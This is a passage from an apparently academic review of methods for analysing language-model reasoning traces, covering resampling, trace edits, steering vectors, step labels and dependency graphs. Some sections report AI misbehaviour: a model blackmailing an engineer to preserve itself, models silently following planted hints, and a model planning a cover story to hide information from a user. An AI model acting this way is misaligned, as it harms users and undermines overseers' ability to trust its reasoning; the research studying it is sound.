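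The result for self-preservation is more convincing than the result for plans. If a plan to threaten Kyle never returns, the trace will rarely end in a threat, so the measure almost guarantees a large effect for plans. Self-preservation has no such link to the outcome. Still, the experiment removed only the model's written statements about survival. The threat to its survival remained in the prompt and could still have influenced it.

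The researchers studied hiring decisions with a design that needed less compute. Qwen3-8B read a résumé and decided whether to interview the candidate for an IT job. For each résumé and candidate name, they generated 500 traces and resampled once from every sentence. They then grouped the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters by meaning, and calculated each cluster's effect as the average change in the probability of a "yes" after one of its sentences. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified strongly favoured a "no". Although a single continuation gives almost no information about one sentence's effect, the average over many similar sentences can be quite precise.

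In a further experiment, a model answered multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, the researchers chose a trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the question, added the first sentence of the trace, then the first two, and so on, and had the model finish 100 times from each point. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they included more sentences, so the hint's influence was spread over many steps. The word "Wait" also appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint, so the mix of step types probably changed too.

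### Inserted and edited text

Many earlier experiments inserted sentences the model would not have written itself. *Thought Branches* tested whether this matters by adding sentences that might deter blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten, some came from other models, and some came from the same model in another context. The researchers compared these with sentences the model produced when they resampled at the same point.

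In the blackmail scenario, 25% to 28% of the foreign sentences had no visible effect on the text around them, compared with 11% of the resampled ones. Similar shares of foreign sentences (62% to 65%) and resampled ones (67%) changed the model's immediate plan. But the foreign sentences hardly changed how often the model ended in blackmail, whereas some of the resampled ones eliminated it. A change in the next few steps can therefore poorly predict a change in the outcome.

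Models are also good at recovering from edits in mathematics, science and logic. For *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata edited traces from nine models on 1,157 problems that all nine had solved. They cut each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, made an edit, and let the same model continue eight times. They used seven edits:

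- a correct next step from another model
- a paraphrase of the whole trace so far
- random characters
- a paragraph from Wikipedia
- a wrong next step
- a false mathematical fact
- the opening of an unrelated trace.

In most cases, the models still answered nearly all the problems correctly in at least five of the eight continuations. They did worse when the edit came early, and the smallest model was the least robust. Recovery also made many traces much longer, especially after a Wikipedia paragraph.

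A language model then labelled each of the next 20 sentences as expressing doubt or not. In unedited traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. This share rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing instead lowered it to 7.6%, as the models continued in the style of the paraphrased text, where only 6.8% of sentences expressed doubt. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. Seven of the nine models wrote shorter traces after paraphrasing, while the other two wrote more than three times as much as before.

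Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is a central mechanism by which models recover. The paraphrasing result fits this, but a paraphrase changes the wording, the length and the amount of doubt together, so any of them could have lowered accuracy. They came closer to isolating doubt by adding the word "Wait" after each edit on the logic problems. For edits at the 10% point, the share of problems that models still solved reliably rose by 20.5 percentage points after an unrelated opening, by 3.0 after a paraphrase, and by only about 1 after a wrong step or false fact. Forced doubt seems to help mostly when a model has lost track of the question. The other gains may also be small because there was little room to improve.

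In another test, one model continued another model's edited trace. QwQ-32B reliably solved 97% to 99% of the problems, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model reliably solved 65% to 68%, regardless of which model had written the start. Recovery from an edit therefore depends mostly on the model that continues the trace.

### Steering the activations

Instead of editing the text, researchers can push the model's activations in a chosen direction while it writes. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, did this with three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o first labelled their traces for 500 tasks, using six step types. The steering vector for a type *c* is

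*u*_c = (mean activation in steps of type *c*) − (mean activation over all the data).

They scaled each vector to the size of an average activation. They chose the layer where it had the most influence on the next token, ignoring early layers that mainly represent individual words. They then added or subtracted the vector while the model worked on 50 new tasks, and GPT-4o labelled the results.

The first two columns of numbers below give the average share of sentences for five distilled reasoning models and five ordinary models without steering. The last column describes the steering results for the three models.

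| Step type | Reasoning models | Ordinary models | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 4% | 1% | More when added, less when subtracted |
| Expressing uncertainty | 9% | 2% | More when added, less when subtracted |
| Testing examples | 6% | 5% | More when added, less when subtracted |
| Adding knowledge | 15% | 24% | More when added, in a printed example |
| Initialising | 7% | 9% | Not tested |
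| Deduction | 52% | 57% | Not tested |

Venhoff and colleagues show the size of each change only in a bar chart. They also print a model's reasoning on a card-probability problem before and after steering it to add knowledge. Three of the first nine labelled parts add knowledge in the original, and six do in the steered version. The researchers did not steer initialising or deduction, because these are not specific to reasoning models.

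The experiment makes it credible that the vectors influence the behaviours they came from. But GPT-4o provided the labels for both building and testing the vectors. If it counts every "Wait" as backtracking, a vector that merely makes the model write "Wait" would pass the test. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes mislabelled steps. A random vector of the same size would be a useful control, because a strong push in any direction might make a model hesitate. The study also measured only how the models reasoned, not whether steering improved their answers.

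*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) relies less on the labeller because it also measures backtracking directly from the output tokens. It reports that a direction already present in the model's activations before reasoning training causes backtracking only after that training. The same change in activations can therefore affect the step types differently depending on how the model was trained.

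### Training a model to write less

In ThinkARM, Li and colleagues compared a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with three versions that other researchers had trained to reason more briefly. The three training methods were L1, ThinkPrune and one by Arora and Zanette.

| Model | Average tokens | Analyse | Implement | Explore | Verify | Tokens of verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9,897 | 26.9% | 34.4% | 13.2% | 11.4% | 1,131 |
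| L1 | 2,437 | 18.3% | 34.0% | 15.1% | 7.0% | 170 |
| ThinkPrune | 4,054 | 20.8% | 39.4% | 10.7% | 8.4% | 339 |
| Arora and Zanette | 5,312 | 28.3% | 36.9% | 8.8% | 9.9% | 528 |

All three methods cut verification proportionally more than the rest of the trace. L1 shortened traces by 75% and verification by 85%, while Arora and Zanette's method shortened traces by 46% and verification by 53%. Only ThinkPrune shifted the text towards implementation, although Li and colleagues say L1 did too. Implementation's share of L1's traces stayed the same, while the share spent on reading and answering grew, since even a short trace has to restate the question and give an answer.

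They conclude that similar savings in length can come with quite different changes in reasoning. But the savings weren't similar, and the shorter a model's traces were, the smaller the share of their text that was verification. Trace length might therefore explain the share of verification as well as the choice of method does. It could also explain why some patterns disappeared, such as the loop from analysis to verification and back, which was L1's clearest loss (mutual information 0.38). Comparing the methods at the same average length would separate the two explanations.

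### Teaching behaviours before reinforcement learning

Of the two Countdown models in Gandhi and colleagues' study, the Qwen model learned more than the Llama model, and it also checked and backtracked more from the start. To test whether these early behaviours affect later learning, the researchers fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on a small set of example traces, then ran the same reinforcement learning as before.

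Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote five sets of examples. One contained all four behaviours, one contained only backtracking, and the other three combined backtracking with one other behaviour. As controls, the researchers used traces with no reasoning and traces of placeholder tokens, which matched the length of those with all four behaviours. With examples that included backtracking, Llama matched the Qwen model's improvement. It did equally well when all the examples contained the four behaviours but reached wrong solutions. With either control, it stayed at around 30% to 35%, about the same as without examples.

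These results are good evidence that something in the example reasoning, and not just its length or a correct final answer, made the later training work. They don't fully isolate the behaviours, because the placeholder tokens also lack arithmetic, full sentences and any attempt at the problem. A better control would be sensible solutions that never check or backtrack. Every successful set also included backtracking, so the experiment can't show whether verification alone would have been enough.

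A second experiment partly fills the first gap. The researchers sorted mathematical web pages by whether they contained the behaviours, had a model rewrite both groups in the same format, and trained a separate version of Llama on 8.3 million tokens from each group. After reinforcement learning, the version trained on pages with the behaviours did about as well as Qwen, while the other version improved only a little.

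When the examples contained all four behaviours, backtracking and verification increased during reinforcement learning, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. Labelling traces only after reinforcement learning would therefore have given a misleading picture of what the model had learned from the examples.

### Changing the content or the order of training traces

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) examines which properties of one model's traces matter when another model learns from them. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct mathematics traces, then repeated the training with altered versions of the data. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

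| Training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Unaltered | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| All keywords such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5% |
| 67% of steps replaced with steps from other traces | 52.0% |

They conclude that structure matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. This is too strong, although large changes to structure clearly did more harm than most changes to content. Replacing every digit changes only content, yet it severely reduced the model's accuracy. Altering the structure of only 33% of the steps gave accuracies of 62.3% to 63.7%, about the same as the milder changes to content. Small differences may also be noise, since removing 20%, 50% and 100% of the keywords gave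 accuracies of 62.3%, 65.9% and 63.0%, which don't fall steadily as more keywords are removed.

"Structure" in this experiment also includes the links between steps, as well as the order of step types. If a step uses a result from the step before it, shuffling separates the two and makes a valid deduction baseless. Replacing steps with coherent steps from other problems did the most harm, even though a replacement could have the same type as the original. This suggests that the links between steps matter at least as much as their types. A direct test would replace each step with one of the same type from another problem, which would preserve the label sequence but break all the links.

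Training on the shuffled data also produced a model that looked reflective but reasoned badly. More than 92% of its responses began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. A labeller would find more backtracking in its traces than in those of a model trained on correctly ordered traces, even though it was less accurate.

### Frequent branching in fine-tuning data

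The choice of teacher model can matter even when all its answers are correct. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected correct traces from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for the same roughly 500,000 mathematics problems. They fine-tuned four student models on each set of traces. Three of the students scored about 5 percentage points higher when trained on gpt-oss-120b's traces than on DeepSeek-R1's, and the fourth scored 21 points higher.

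A language model labelled each step as propose (start a different line of reasoning), deduce, verify or backtrack. Proposals made up 33.3% of DeepSeek-R1's steps and 22.5% of gpt-oss-120b's. A proposal was followed by another with probability 0.53 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.34 for gpt-oss-120b. A student fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces also made consecutive proposals more often than one fine-tuned on gpt-oss-120b's.

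The evidence so far is only correlational, because the two teachers differ in many other ways. The researchers therefore kept the teacher the same and removed some of DeepSeek-R1's traces. They ranked the traces by the share of steps containing words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively", and retrained two students for the same number of training steps. The figures are average accuracies on five benchmarks.

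| DeepSeek-R1 traces used | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57.4% | 49.5% |
| Without the 20% with the most branching words | 59.4% | 51.2% |
| Without the 20% with the fewest branching words | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| Without the longest 20% | 54.5% | 44.4% |

The comparison with the longest traces rules out the explanation that the filter works simply by removing long traces. The filter could still work by changing which problems the student practises, since branching words are probably more common on some kinds of problem. Generating several traces per problem and training on the ones with the least branching would keep the problems the same.

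This result is consistent with the benefits of backtracking on Countdown, because more of a behaviour can help when it is rare and hurt when it is already common. Gandhi and colleagues added backtracking to a model that hardly used it, whereas Li and colleagues reduced branching in traces that already had a lot of it.

### From a changed sequence to a changed answer

Suppose that training a model to be brief lowers the share of its steps that are checks from 11% to 7%, and its accuracy from 60% to 55%. The model may have missed errors that the lost checks would have caught. But the training also changed the model's weights, so it may plan worse or calculate less carefully, and it might have made the same extra errors even with all its checks in place. Labelling the steps more precisely can't distinguish these explanations, because both are consistent with the same labels and the same accuracy.

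To test the checks themselves, a researcher has to change them while keeping the trained model fixed:

1. Stop the trained model's traces at points where it sometimes writes a check and sometimes does something else.
2. Sample several possible next steps from the model at each point, and label them.
3. Randomly assign each run to continue from a check, from another step of similar length, or without interference. Insert enough checks to bring their share back to 11%.
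4. Let the model finish every run and compare the accuracy of the three groups.

The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Condition | If the missing checks caused the drop | If they had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 60% |
| Trained model | 55% | 55% |
| Trained model with checks restored | 60% | 55% |
| Trained model with other steps added | 55% | 55% |

The condition with other steps shows whether extra text alone would help. Sampling the checks from the trained model avoids a problem seen in the blackmail experiment, where sentences not sampled from the model had weak effects. The researcher also has to count the checks in the finished traces, since a model that receives an extra check may leave out a later one. LOT's rewriting test had a similar aim, but it changed many features of a trace at once.

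The test needs about 1,700 independent runs per condition for a difference of five percentage points to equal three standard errors. A real study would need more, because runs on the same question are correlated.

Even this design can't fully separate a step's type from its content, because one check may confirm a correct answer and another may replace it with a wrong one. The researcher should therefore use many different checks at each point and average their effects. The average shows how much this model's usual checks help. A model that checks more carefully could benefit more from the same number of checks.

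## What a label sequence leaves out of the text

One check can correct an answer and another can spoil it, yet both get the same label. Every labelling scheme loses some information in this way, and a theorem limits what can remain. Let *T* be a question together with the model's trace, *S* = *f*(*T*) the label sequence, and *Y* an outcome such as whether the answer is correct. Then

*I*(*S*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *Y*),

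where *I* is mutual information. The labels depend only on the text, so they can't reveal anything about the outcome that the text doesn't. The two sides are equal only if the text adds nothing about the outcome once the labels are known. Reducing the labels further, to shares or a transition matrix, can only lose more.

A label chosen from eight types holds at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues labelled with eight types averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. With one label per sentence, a label sequence of average length holds at most 432 bits, or about 0.1 bits per token of the trace. The real figure is lower because some types are much more common than others.

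Still, a yes-or-no outcome needs only one bit, so the 432-bit limit doesn't show whether labels are good enough for a particular question, which depends on what they leave out.

### Content and truth

A label records what a step does, so a wrong calculation gets the same label as a correct one. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the structure of a trace reveals about whether its steps are correct. A language model judged which earlier steps each step depended on. The researchers then trained a neural network on these links and the positions of the steps, without any of the text, to predict a second language model's verdicts on the steps. The second model was GPT-5 Mini.

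The network identified 66.5% of redundant steps, but only 7.9% of hallucinated steps and 7.0% of partly hallucinated ones. Guessing evenly among the three verdicts (correct, partly hallucinated and hallucinated) would have found a third of each, so the network probably classified nearly every step as correct. This suggests that the signal is weak, but doesn't prove that it is absent. The contrast makes sense because a step's redundancy depends on the other steps, while its truth depends on its own content. The network used links instead of step types, so this is only indirect evidence about label sequences.

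Some errors are hard to find even in the full text of a trace. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of grade-school mathematics, distinguishes failures visible in the trace itself, such as a wrong equation, from failures that a reader can see only by comparing the trace with the problem. Suppose the trace about Maria's £50 had read "50 − 8 = 42" and then "42 + 8 = 50, as required". Both equations are true and the check succeeds, but Maria spent £18. The labels would still be read, plan, calculate, check, answer.

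### Scope

Steps of the same type can affect very different amounts of the solution. *ReasoningFlow*'s labelling guide gives two examples of planning: "Alternatively, maybe I can think in terms of permutations with restrictions" and "Let me calculate the numerator". The first could change the rest of the solution, but the second affects only the next line.

The backtracking steps in *ReasonOps* are another example. Most of them only rechecked a detail. Lee and colleagues had a language model judge sort these steps, and a smaller set of hypothesizing steps, into three scopes. The judge saw the whole trace, with the text marked from one such step to the next of the same type. The examples come from the judge's instructions.

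| Scope | Example | Backtracking (1,294 steps) | Hypothesizing (192 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rechecks one detail | "wait, 3 × 7 = 21 not 18" | 85.4% | 80.2% |
| Reopens one case or part | "let me reconsider case 2" | 12.8% | 18.2% |
| Changes the strategy | "let me use Gauss's law instead of Coulomb" | 1.6% | 1.6% |

A reader who took "backtracking" literally and counted all 1,294 steps as changes of approach would overestimate such changes about sixtyfold.

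These figures come from one automatic judge and one set of questions. The method may also miss slow changes of strategy. If a model writes "wait" several times while abandoning an approach, it produces several short stretches, each of which may look like a small correction. The result also depends as much on how the label is defined as on how the models behave. *ReasonOps* assigns the label by the first three words of a sentence, whereas Gandhi and colleagues reserved "backtracking" for explicitly dropping an approach, so they would have counted most of these steps as verification or not at all. Separate labels for the three scopes would avoid much of this loss, though changes of strategy would then be very rare.

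### Effect

The two invented traces below are for the problem about eggs in 7 boxes of 12. They have the same label sequence under *ReasoningFlow*'s step types, but the checking step corrects the error in one trace and repeats it in the other.

| Step | Corrected trace | Repeated trace | Step type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I will multiply 7 by 12. | I will multiply 7 by 12. | Planning |
| 2 | 7 × 12 = 82. | 7 × 12 = 82. | Reasoning |
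| 3 | Let me double-check. | Let me double-check. | Planning |
| 4 | 70 + 14 = 84, so 82 was wrong. | 70 + 12 = 82, as before. | Reasoning |
| 5 | There are 84 eggs. | There are 82 eggs. | Conclusion |

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often checks change an answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. They used a language model to find every point where a trace reached a possible answer, and called the text between two such points a reflection. Over 90% of reflections ended with the same answer or another correct one. Usually, under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

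The 2% figure understates how useful checking is, because a check can correct an answer only if the answer is wrong. If a fifth of reflections started from a wrong answer, the 2% that corrected one would be a tenth of those that could have. The study also leaves out errors that a model corrects before giving its first answer.

Another experiment shows how counting checks can mislead. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on traces cut off after the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Models trained on the traces with the most checks were 4.05 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the traces with the fewest. Of that gain, 3.75 points came from more accurate first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. A researcher who saw only the number of checks and the accuracy might wrongly conclude that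 the gain came mainly from checks catching errors.

### Dependence

A label sequence also doesn't show which steps the answer rests on. In the corrected trace, the answer of 84 comes from step 4 and owes nothing to the wrong product in step 2, but the labels give both steps the same role. A dependency graph records this by linking each step to the earlier steps it draws on. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee and colleagues use 14 types of link to join their eight types of step and the text of the question. These are the links for the two egg traces:

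| From | To | Link type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Step 1 | proceed | The question motivates the plan |
| Step 1 | Step 2 | execute | The calculation carries out the plan |
| Question | Steps 2 and 4 | infer | The question supplies the numbers |
| Step 2 | Step 3 | verify | The model sets out to check this result |
| Step 3 | Step 4 | execute | The second calculation carries out the check |
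| Step 2 | Step 4 | attack (corrected) or support (repeated) | The second result contradicts or confirms the first |
| Step 4 | Step 5 | infer | The answer follows from the second result |

The graphs differ in one link, which shows whether the check changed the result. In the corrected trace, the "infer" links lead from the answer back to step 4 and the question, so the error in step 2 played no part in the answer. The links don't show that step 4 of the repeated trace is false. To detect false steps, Lee and colleagues had Gemini-3-Flash judge each reasoning step, given the earlier steps connected to it.

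Link types also record a reflection's verdict on the step it comments on, which the step type alone leaves out. "I think that's it" and "I'm clearly making a mistake here" are both reflections, but the first has a positive link to the step and the second has a negative one. In the mathematics and science traces of three reasoning models, steps with a positive comment were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% for uncertain comments and 45.6% for negative ones.

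### Errors that never reach the answer

Lee and colleagues used the links and verdicts together to trace what happened to each error. On average, 79.6% of errors in the reasoning models' traces never reached a final answer, 6.0% fed into a correct answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. The number of errors in a trace is therefore a poor predictor of whether its answer is wrong.

These percentages are averages over six combinations of model and benchmark, so GPT-oss's 61 errors on a mathematics competition count as much as QwQ's 3,398 errors on science questions. Pooling all the errors gives 82.8%, 6.0% and 11.2%. Errors led to a wrong answer more often in the ordinary models, with rates of 38% for Qwen2.5-32B and 60% for DeepSeek-V3 on the science questions.

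A missing link would make an error look unused when it wasn't, so the researchers inspected 30 unused errors by hand. Only 10% were due to a missing link. In 40% the model had switched to another strategy, and in 33% it had explicitly corrected the step. Relabelling DeepSeek-R1's competition traces with GPT-5.1 barely changed the share of errors that went unused, from 89.3% to 89.7%. But the share that led to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%, and the share that fed into a correct one rose from 3.7% to 9.2%. The finding that most errors go unused is therefore much more reliable than the split of the remaining errors between wrong and correct answers.

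The judge's verdicts are less reliable than the unused share. People checked 153 steps that the judge had marked as errors and found that 61% were clear errors, 19% were errors to some extent and 20% were not errors.

The graphs also show the early corrections that Kang and colleagues left out. Reasoning models checked a step mid-solution an average of 19.1 times per trace, compared with 6.1 checks of a whole solution. When a model explicitly contradicted an earlier step, the judge rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements as correct. Replacements contributed to a correct final answer in 20% of cases, compared with 5% for the original steps. These mid-solution checks seem more useful than most checks of a finished answer, but they are not always needed, since the judge rated most of the contradicted steps as correct.

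### Graphs of claims

With logic puzzles, researchers can check the content of a trace without relying on a language model's verdict. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) built graphs whose nodes are single claims, such as "The cell at row 3 and column 4 is 9". Pattern matching and GPT-5.2 extracted the claims from each trace. A program then compared them with the puzzle's clues and solution, and GPT-5-mini identified which earlier claims each one followed from.

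In one example, Qwen3-235B solved the same puzzle twice. One graph is compact, with most claims leading towards the solution, while the other spreads over many side branches. Berdoz and colleagues measure the difference with an efficiency score,

*η* = (log |*V*| − *H*) / (log |*V*| − log |*C*\*|).

Here |*V*| is the number of claims in the graph and |*C*\*| is the number needed to state the solution. *H* is the entropy of a unit of flow across all claims. The flow starts evenly divided among the claims with no premises and splits equally wherever a claim has several outgoing links, so *H* is high when the flow is spread over many claims. Suppose a graph has 100 claims, the solution needs 10, and the flow has the same entropy as an even split among 40 claims. Then *η* = log(100/40) / log(100/10) ≈ 0.40.

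Across 85 solved puzzles, efficiency was almost unrelated to the number of tokens (correlation −0.05), but it was higher when more of the graph supported the solution (0.55). A correct answer is also a poor indicator of how much of a trace was true or necessary. In the traces of 35 solved puzzles, 10% of the checked claims were false and only 43% of all claims supported the solution. In the traces of 10 failed puzzles, 22% of the checked claims were false and 33% of all claims supported the solution.

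The value of *η* depends heavily on how researchers count claims. Repeated extractions from one DeepSeek trace gave an average of 0.84, but leaving out the claims taken directly from the final solution gave about 0.14 for DeepSeek traces. Scores are comparable only when they are calculated the same way.

### What graphs cost

Graphs restore information about which steps depend on which, and if the steps also carry verdicts, they restore some information about whether the steps are true and what effect they have. But graphs take far more work to produce than labels. Labelling the 1,260 traces for *ReasoningFlow* cost about $2,600 in language model fees, or roughly $2 per trace, whereas labelling a trace with *ReasonOps* costs almost nothing. Automatic labellers also agree with people much less on the links between steps than on step types.

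Berdoz and colleagues checked 200 inferences by hand and found 151 (75.5%) fully correct. Most of the rest lacked a premise, and few had a false link. If errors were independent, a chain of five inferences would be fully correct only about a quarter of the time. Such errors matter more for a claim about one trace ("the answer rests on step 12") than for an average. Repeating the extraction on the same trace gave a somewhat different set of claims, with an average overlap of 79% to 98% depending on the model. Each new kind of puzzle also needs its own types of claim and its own checking program, so the method doesn't extend easily to advice or debate.

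It seems sensible to label steps first and build graphs only for questions about what an answer depends on, perhaps using only a sample of the traces. One can also keep the text alongside the graph. For example, Zhang and colleagues had a language model compare the overall organisation of two traces using summaries of their steps, then judge the quality of individual steps on the main path to the answer using their full text.

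### When labels are enough

Labels alone predict correct answers surprisingly well. In *ReasonOps*, Lee and colleagues trained a small neural network to rank traces for the same problem using only their label sequences. A second classifier used label statistics and the opening phrases of the steps. The table gives the AUC for telling correct from incorrect traces of the same problem.

| Predictor | Trained on six benchmarks together | Trained on each benchmark separately |
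|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.701 | 0.703 |
| Labels and opening phrases | 0.701 | 0.723 |
| Number of steps starting with "wait" | 0.600 | 0.603 |
| Length of the trace | 0.507 | 0.551 |
| The model's own verdict after reading its trace | 0.512 | 0.512 |

The order and mix of steps carry information about correctness, and the labels alone reached 0.664 after half the trace. The two classifiers tied at 0.701, but the second used only the opening phrases of steps, not the calculations and arguments that followed, so the tie doesn't show that the rest of the text is irrelevant. The second was also a different kind of classifier, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the phrases add.

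The model's own verdict, based on the whole trace, was barely better than guessing. This is consistent with the information limit, which concerns what the text contains, not what a particular reader gets out of it. The models had no training for this task and also tended to call wrong traces correct.

Part of the 0.701 may come from the predictor recognising the stronger of the 12 models by their habits. Banfi and colleagues avoid this problem by predicting correctness for one model at a time. Without reading the text, their network was right for 65% to 71% of traces on science questions, compared with 58% to 66% for a simple prediction from length. However, it compared traces across different problems, so it may have learned to recognise hard problems.

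Labels probably help predict correctness because a model that has trouble with a problem takes different steps. For example, a model that runs into a contradiction may restart, try alternatives or check the same result repeatedly, all of which affect the labels.

Deception need not change the sequence of steps. "I will tell the user where this answer came from" and "I will not tell the user where this answer came from" are both plans. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes two traces in which a model hides information from a user. In one, the model openly plans a cover story. In the other, it presents the omission as offering "a different perspective", which even a reader of the full text might not recognise as concealment. Two cases are too few to show how common either form is, but in both, the evidence is in the wording of the steps. A researcher could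 add a step type for planning to withhold information, but the labeller would still have to detect the deception from the text.

Finding the step where an AI agent went wrong also seems to depend on wording. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) used a classifier to find the step that a benchmark marks as the error, based only on the agent's written reasoning. The classifier picked the right step in 95.2% of runs. None of the error steps contained a formatted block of code, while many other steps did. Yet removing all such formatting raised accuracy to 96.2%, so the classifier didn't need it. Accuracy this high may be peculiar to the benchmark, and the study didn't test step types. But it shows that when wording makes a prediction easy, a classifier can do without a visible difference in form.

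### Reading pairs with the same labels

Before relying on labels to answer a new question, a researcher can look for traces with the same label sequence and read them side by side. Long traces rarely match exactly, so the researcher may need to merge repeated labels, compare shorter stretches or take the pairs with the smallest edit distance. The most informative pairs have different outcomes, such as one correct and one incorrect answer to the same problem. The reader shouldn't know which trace had which outcome, and should note every difference relevant to the question.

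Exact matches between label sequences also limit how accurately any rule can predict correctness from the labels alone. If 40 traces share a sequence and 28 of them are correct, the rule must make the same prediction for all 40, so it will be wrong about at least 12, however much data was used to build it.

If a reader finds no relevant difference in 30 randomly chosen pairs, such differences could still occur in up to about 10% of pairs. A difference that keeps appearing shows what to add. If some checks correct an answer and others repeat it, they need two step types instead of one, and if answers rest on different steps, a graph is needed to show this. If the pairs differ mainly in whether their statements are true, someone has to check the statements.

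## What the written trace leaves out of the model's computation

Reading traces side by side can show details that the labels miss, but it can't show computation that the model didn't write down. A model performs billions of calculations for each token, and only the chosen token enters the trace. A step type describes what the text appears to do, so the line "Dividing 84 by 12 gives 7, so the product holds" counts as a check whether the answer 84 was still uncertain in the model's computation or had been fixed long before.

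The text and the computation can come apart in three ways:

| Gap | What happens | What the labels show |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | The model writes a trace, but the developer withholds it | Only the steps of the final answer or of a summary |
| Unwritten reasoning | The model works something out in its activations without writing it down | Nothing, or a jump to the result |
| Idle steps | The model writes steps that don't affect its answer | Plans, calculations and checks that look like any others |

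### Reasoning that developers hide

For the three ThinkARM models with hidden traces, Li and colleagues could label only the final answers. Exploration made up 0.4% to 1.0% of these answers, about as little as in ordinary models. The three models may explore much more in their hidden traces, since a model writes its final answer as a tidy account after it has finished exploring. A fair comparison would set these answers beside the final answers of open models, without their traces.

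Researchers' access to a model's reasoning depends on the company and the settings. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists what several companies made available in May 2026. OpenAI returned summaries of the reasoning and the number of reasoning tokens, but not the tokens themselves. Anthropic had settings to return the full text or a model-written summary, but its Fable and Mythos models omitted the reasoning by default.

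A summary is a poor substitute for the trace, because one sentence such as "I checked the result in two ways" may stand for forty steps. The summary's label sequence describes how the summary is organised. The trace's token count at least shows how much text the summary leaves out.

### When the answer settles

The forced-answer method, which stops a trace and makes the model answer at once, can also show when the model arrives at its answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies it after every sentence of a trace, which gives a series of answers *A*₀, *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ, where *A*₀ is the answer before any reasoning. If the series for the egg problem were 82, 82, 84, 84, 84, the answer would last change at the second of the four sentences.

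On Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32% of queries, averaged over all datasets. The model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. On multiple-choice questions, about half the traces of all three Qwen3 models contained no change. The answer almost never changed when the task was to select a software tool.

The title's claim that models "decide early" goes further than this evidence. For multiple-choice questions, Datta and colleagues recorded the most probable option, so a narrow lead counted the same as near certainty. With four options, a random first guess would match the eventual answer a quarter of the time. On multiple-choice and numeric questions, the answer also changed briefly and then changed back about three times per trace, so the point at which it "settles" depends on how long it must stay unchanged to count as settled.

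Steps written after the answer stabilizes may still be useful, since a check can confirm a correct answer without changing it. Datta and colleagues used simple rules to stop the model once its answer seemed stable. This saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by 2%, so some of the text they cut did affect the answer, though most of it did not.

Researchers can also look for the answer in the activations before the model writes anything. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* with five ordinary chat models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They separately averaged the activations before "yes" answers and those before "no" answers, then used the difference between the two averages to predict the answers to new questions. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B.

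| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC for predicting the answer in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging statements about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The answer was hardest to predict on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most. In the other four models, the AUC for logical deduction was even lower, at 0.69 to 0.78. This suggests that the text helps produce the answer on some tasks but mostly accompanies an answer the model already has on others. The same step type could therefore be necessary in one dataset but not in another.

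An answer formed early can still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning about anachronisms with a misleading version, every model changed more than half of its answers, although the original answers had been almost perfectly predictable. The written reasoning clearly influenced the models' final answers.

Cox and colleagues also pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model wrote. In one case the model then supported its new answer with the false claim that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player", where the original trace had used a true premise. Both are stated as recalled facts, so a labeller would probably give them the same type, even though the false one seems to have supported an answer the researchers had imposed. The same kind of push rarely changed a reasoning model's answer, so these results may not apply to long traces.

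### Labels from text and labels from activations

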